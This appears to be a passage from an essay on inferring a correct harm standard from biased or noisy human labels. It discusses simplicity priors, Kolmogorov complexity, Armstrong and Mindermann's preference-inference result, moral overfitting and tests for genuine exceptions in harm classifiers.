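When the mistakes are random, the correct rule fits 114 more labels than the short one, so a moderate penalty still selects it. When the mistakes come from distrust, the short rule fits the labels better and also takes fewer bits, so no complexity penalty can select the correct rule. The short rule is correct on 850 messages, while the raw labels are correct on 880. The penalised fit is therefore further from the standard than the raw labels are, although the argument predicts that it would be closer.

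More labels from the same people would not help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what economists call identification problems, which do not shrink as the sample grows. Its main examples concern missing data. In July 2025, 67.1% of households responded to the US Current Population Survey, and interviewing more households at the same response rate would not reveal how nonrespondents differ from respondents. Only a different type of data or an added assumption can help. For the messages about the minority group, the new data might be labels from members of that group or from auditors who check each message against the written policy.

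### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity, the most general measure, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the description, so it also depends on the choice of programming language. Suppose each word takes 10 bits and two rules concern questions about lethal doses. "Layperson" means anyone who is not a clinician.

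| Rule | Language with the word "anyone" | Language without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag all the questions | "anyone", 10 bits | "layperson or clinician", 30 bits |
| Flag all except clinicians' questions | "anyone except clinician", 30 bits | "layperson", 10 bits |

In one language the exception adds 20 bits, and in the other it saves 20.

The invariance theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every description x,

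| K_A(x) − K_B(x) | ≤ c

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity in each language. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, and it does not depend on x. For very long descriptions, the choice of language therefore hardly matters. The theorem does not fix which of two short rules is the simpler. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the constant can be arbitrarily large. If c is 1,000 bits, either of the two rules about lethal doses could be shorter by hundreds of bits in some permitted language.

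Enough data can outweigh the choice of language, because in a two-part code the number of bits needed to encode mistakes grows with the number of labels, while c stays the same. If one rule's mistakes take 0.01 bits more per label than another's, the difference reaches 10,000 bits after a million labels. But more data doesn't help us choose between two rules that fit the labels equally well, and if the labels are biased, it can lead us to choose a biased rule.

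Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the useful notion of simplicity applies to classes of rules rather than single rules. The measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. It doesn't depend on the language the rules are written in, and the number of parameters alone doesn't determine it. Sterkenburg (2026), a sequel with the same main title, gives the example of sine curves with one adjustable parameter, which can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. A developer can therefore measure how flexible a family of classifiers is without choosing a language, but this doesn't show whether a particular exception is simple.

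When a developer builds a harm classifier on a pretrained language model, that model acts as the language in which the classifier's rules are encoded. An exception takes few bits if the model already represents the distinction it needs. But the model may also have learned from its training text to associate some groups' names with crime. A rule that relies on those associations would then count as simple, whether or not they are fair.

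The one real advantage of a pretrained model as a description language is that it usually exists before the harm labels do. Sterkenburg cites a standard textbook's conclusion that the error guarantees hold for any description language chosen independently of the training sample. That condition fails if the pretraining text included the labelled examples.

The philosopher John Norton, whose objection Sterkenburg discusses, holds that shorter claims are more likely to be true only in a language chosen to make true claims short. On this view, a pretrained model helps because its training text contained facts about people and medicines, and brevity adds nothing. Dominitz and Manski likewise know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

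It is unclear whether the correct standard of harm is short. Cisco's definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and still left gaps. But participants in the study of the invented pool rule handled exceptions they had never seen, which suggests that a few reasons can generate many exceptions. A correct standard is more likely to be short if it states those reasons than if it lists clauses.

Reviewers' reactions to a rule are a poor guide to its simplicity. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people of how plausible computer-learned rules were. The study found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they preferred longer ones.

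### Separating what people want from how they err

Even with an agreed language, anyone who sees only the labels has to infer both the standard and the errors. Armstrong and Mindermann study a general form of this problem, in which an observer knows how a person behaves and tries to infer what the person wants.

They describe the person with a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour π when p(R) = π.

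Every reward function is compatible with some planner, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no account of what the person wants. A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest compatible pair, but Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs from π that are about as simple as any:

- **Indifferent:** R is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever R is.
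- **Greedy:** R gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy:** R gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose a labeller allows a question about killing weeds but blocks both a request for a dangerous pathogen and a nurse's question about lethal doses. The table shows how each account applies to this labeller.

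| Account | What the labeller wants | How that produces the labels | Blocking the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To block dangerous requests | Mostly correctly, with a misunderstanding about nurses | A mistake |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed habit | Not a mistake |
| Greedy | Exactly these labels | Perfectly | Intended |
| Anti-greedy | The opposite of every label | By always failing | A mistake, like the other two labels |

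All four accounts predict the same labels. To compare their complexity, let K be Kolmogorov complexity in a fixed language. Applying p to R produces π, so for every compatible pair

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

where a is the length of the short program that applies one to the other. Another short program, of length b, turns π into a degenerate pair, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

No compatible pair, including the reasonable one, can therefore be more than a + b bits simpler than a degenerate pair.

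Reversing the preferences is just as easy. Suppose the planner p turns the reward R into the policy π, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward the way p treats its negative. Then −p applied to −R also gives π, and the two minus signs take only a few extra bits. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a labeller who wants to prevent harm from one who wants to cause it and consistently fails.

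The result assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour in every situation, so more observation would not help. It also assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that gives the reasonable pair a one-symbol name, but only if they already knew which pair that was. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the argument to some measures of complexity that include running time.

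They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They support the conjecture with qualitative arguments, not a proof. Even without the conjecture, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the reasonable one, so simplicity gives no strong reason to choose the reasonable pair.

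Harm labels show the same ambiguity in a simpler form. Suppose labellers apply a standard f and flip 4% of the labels at random. A reversed standard, which calls harmful whatever f calls harmless, gives every label the same probability if labellers flip 96%, and its description is only one word longer, a "not". Choosing f therefore depends on assuming that labellers are right more often than wrong. This assumption is easy to accept overall, but less so for a narrow set of difficult prompts.

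Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as wanting something or making a mistake and cannot come from observation alone. One common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For two responses with values u and v, the probability of choosing the first is

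eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ) = σ(u − v)

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary reward-model training therefore already includes an assumption about how people err, namely at random and most often when two responses are nearly equal. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, because people also err systematically, and the model then interprets a repeated mistake as a preference.

Data about how someone reached a decision can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and believe she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and believe his cards are better. Knowing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his confident manner would separate the two explanations. Labellers who record which guideline they relied on provide similar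 evidence, if the recorded reason is the real one.

### Moral overfitting and particularism

Philosophers also fit principles to judgements about cases. In *Moral Overfitting* (forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*), Powers describes ethicists as building models that take the facts of a case and output a verdict. When a verdict conflicts with intuition, ethicists usually revise the model, and they have no accepted safeguard against overfitting. Powers identifies four problems with an overfitted model: its added parts are often arbitrary, it could fit almost anything, it predicts new cases badly, and it cannot help identify bad data.

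The main example is Kant, who held that people must always treat persons as ends and never merely as means. This principle does not distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also accepted the husband's superiority in marriage. Powers treats this exception as an extra parameter that fits the principle to the opinions of Kant's time, but does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

A complexity penalty would probably not have removed this parameter. "Except wives" is a short clause, and it would have fitted many judgements, since most people around Kant accepted unequal marriage. A firm commitment to the general principle would have excluded it. Powers recommends some such rigidity, so that a conflict between model and data can cast doubt on either, though a rigid principle can also be wrong.

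Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are equal in every other relevant respect. Testing on held-out cases is also difficult in ethics. Nobody can check a verdict on a moral dilemma as directly as a weather forecaster can check for clouds, and there may be too few trustworthy judgements to set some aside for testing.

The alternative is to be selective about which cases justify a revision. Powers would give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harm one person to save many" generates both the trolley case in which a bystander diverts a runaway trolley towards one person and the case in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop it. It does not so easily generate a case in which a deadly tractor also threatens the five people on the track and hitting the one person stops the tractor. An odd output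 on the tractor case may therefore not justify changing the model.

This approach could go wrong for harm classifiers, because an unusual prompt may be the only example of a serious danger, and the long-tail argument is a reason to fit some isolated examples. Powers concedes that some cases that don't meet the recommendation may be very important for other reasons. But a rare case isn't necessarily an awkward one, since a simple rule such as "stopping a program that keeps a patient alive" covers the ventilator case and others like it.

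Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends particularism, the view that morality does not depend on general principles. The same feature can count against an action in one situation and in favour of it in another, so no finite list of exceptions is enough. For example, including a precise dose might make an answer to a suicidal person more dangerous but an answer to a nurse safer. If Dancy is right, the correct standard has no short description and may have no complete one.

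Even if particularism is true, a developer could still use a short rule. A longer policy could come closer to the correct standard without ever matching it, as polynomials approach the exponential function in Grünwald's example. Someone would always have to judge new cases, however long the written policy was.

### Simplicity as a means to prediction

Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity without claiming that the truth is simple. If a class of classifiers is too flexible for the amount of data, a classifier's training error is not a reliable guide to its error on new data. Someone who wants that reliability has to limit the class's flexibility, as measured by its VC dimension. This is a means-ends argument, because it recommends simplicity only to people who want the reliability.

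Limiting a model to one simple class may exclude every good classifier. Sterkenburg's sequel therefore considers a sequence of increasingly flexible classes and a method called structural risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier with the lowest total of training error and a penalty. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

√[ (d − ln w − ln δ) / m ]

where d is the VC dimension of the class, w is a weight that the developer gives the class in advance, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and m is the number of training examples.

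Suppose a simple class has d = 10 and a training error of 8%, while a flexible class has d = 1,000 and a training error of 2%. The table uses a constant of 1, sets each weight to one half and sets δ to 5%.

| Training examples | Simple class | Flexible class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% + 3.7% = 11.7% | 2% + 31.7% = 33.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% + 0.4% = 8.4% | 2% + 3.2% = 5.2% |

The method selects the simple class with 10,000 examples and the flexible one with a million, although harm is equally complicated in both cases. The preference for simplicity reflects how much complexity the data can support, so it is sensible even for a developer who is certain that the correct standard is complicated. Sterkenburg quotes Grünwald's remark that such a strategy is not true or false but "clever" or "stupid".

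Critics have argued that this defence concedes too much. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out that for every domain in which the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another in which it is less accurate. Sterkenburg accepts this, and replies that the guarantee is only of a classifier close to the best in the chosen class, and that choosing a class that contains a good one takes prior knowledge. Another critic, Kelly, wants a simplicity principle that helps to find the true theory as well as to predict passively, and notes that acting on a prediction can change the data. This matters for harm classifiers because users who are refused may reword their requests.

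Sterkenburg also acknowledges that the theory does not seem to explain why large neural networks predict new data as well as they do. The sequel does not prove that trading fit for simplicity is the only way to get its guarantees, since cross-validation might achieve something similar. For harm labels, the largest limitation is that labellers' shared mistakes count as correct answers, as in the earlier error bounds. The defence therefore justifies a penalty as a way to predict labellers' judgements, but leaves open whether those judgements are right.

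### Finding what a simple model leaves out

If simplicity is a strategy and not a fact about harm, a developer needs a way to tell when a simple model has left out something real. The model's largest errors are an unreliable guide because many come from noise. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of people will approve of an action, and three of the four people asked approve. The 25-point difference equals the standard error for a sample of four, so it could easily be due to chance.

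A flexible model trained on many similar cases can help interpret the difference. If it predicts 52%, the four answers were probably unrepresentative. If it predicts 74%, other cases show the same pattern, and the simple model is probably missing a feature that people respond to.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, applied this idea to data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. They used a flexible model's predictions to find systematic residuals, or errors that follow a predictable pattern, in a simple one. Researchers can then look for a reason behind each pattern and add it to the simple model while keeping that model readable.

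For a harm classifier, the comparison would help to separate random mistakes from regular ones, but a regular difference may still be a bias. In the example of the minority group, a flexible model would accurately predict the labellers' distrust, so the correct rule would seem to make systematic errors. The comparison may also miss a lone exception, because a flexible model that has not memorised it will usually make the same prediction as the general rule.

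### Tests for a real exception

The weaknesses of the argument from simplicity suggest three tests for a proposed exception. The exception should recur with independent labellers, predict verdicts on new cases, and still hold after rewording.

Agreement between independent labels guards against individual mistakes. In the earlier example with a 20% error rate, a second label that agreed with the first made a real exception more likely than not, and a third would raise the probability to 0.88. Agreement is weaker evidence when labellers share a misunderstanding. Suppose that 10 of every 100 rare groups are real exceptions and that everyone mistakes another 5 for exceptions. However many labellers agree, the probability of a real exception cannot rise above 10/15, or 0.67. Labellers with different training and backgrounds are less likely to share a misunderstanding, so recruiting them can help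 more than recruiting a larger number of similar people.

To test whether an exception predicts verdicts on new cases, a researcher states the reason for it and uses that reason to write the cases before seeing any verdicts on them. If the ventilator prompt is harmful because stopping the program could kill a patient, a prompt about stopping an infusion pump's program should be harmful too. Labellers who have not seen the original label then judge these cases, along with similar ones to which the reason does not apply. The exception fails the test if it fits only the prompt it came from.

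Rewording checks whether the exception depends on the right feature. The verdict should stay the same when irrelevant words change and reverse when the feature named in the reason changes. A developer should again run each version several times. The table shows the expected results for three proposed exceptions.

| Proposed exception | Independent labellers | New cases | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
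| Stopping a ventilator's program is harmful | Agree, once they know what the program does | An infusion pump's program gets the same verdict | "Shut down the software that runs the breathing machine" is still harmful |
| Killing a zombie process is harmful | Disagree, if they know the term | Removing other finished programs is harmless | "Clear a finished program from the process list" is harmless |
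| Any message that names a certain group is harmful | Agree, if they share the distrust | Other messages that name the group get the same verdict | The verdict changes when another group's name replaces it |

The bias against the group could pass the first two tests and fail only the third. Similarly, a preference for length may recur and predict new choices, but padding a response with empty sentences would reveal it.

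The rewording test requires someone to decide which changes should make no difference, and that decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The decision is easy for a group's name. It is harder for the statement "I am a nurse", which is relevant if true but which anyone can type, so policy writers have to decide how much it should count.
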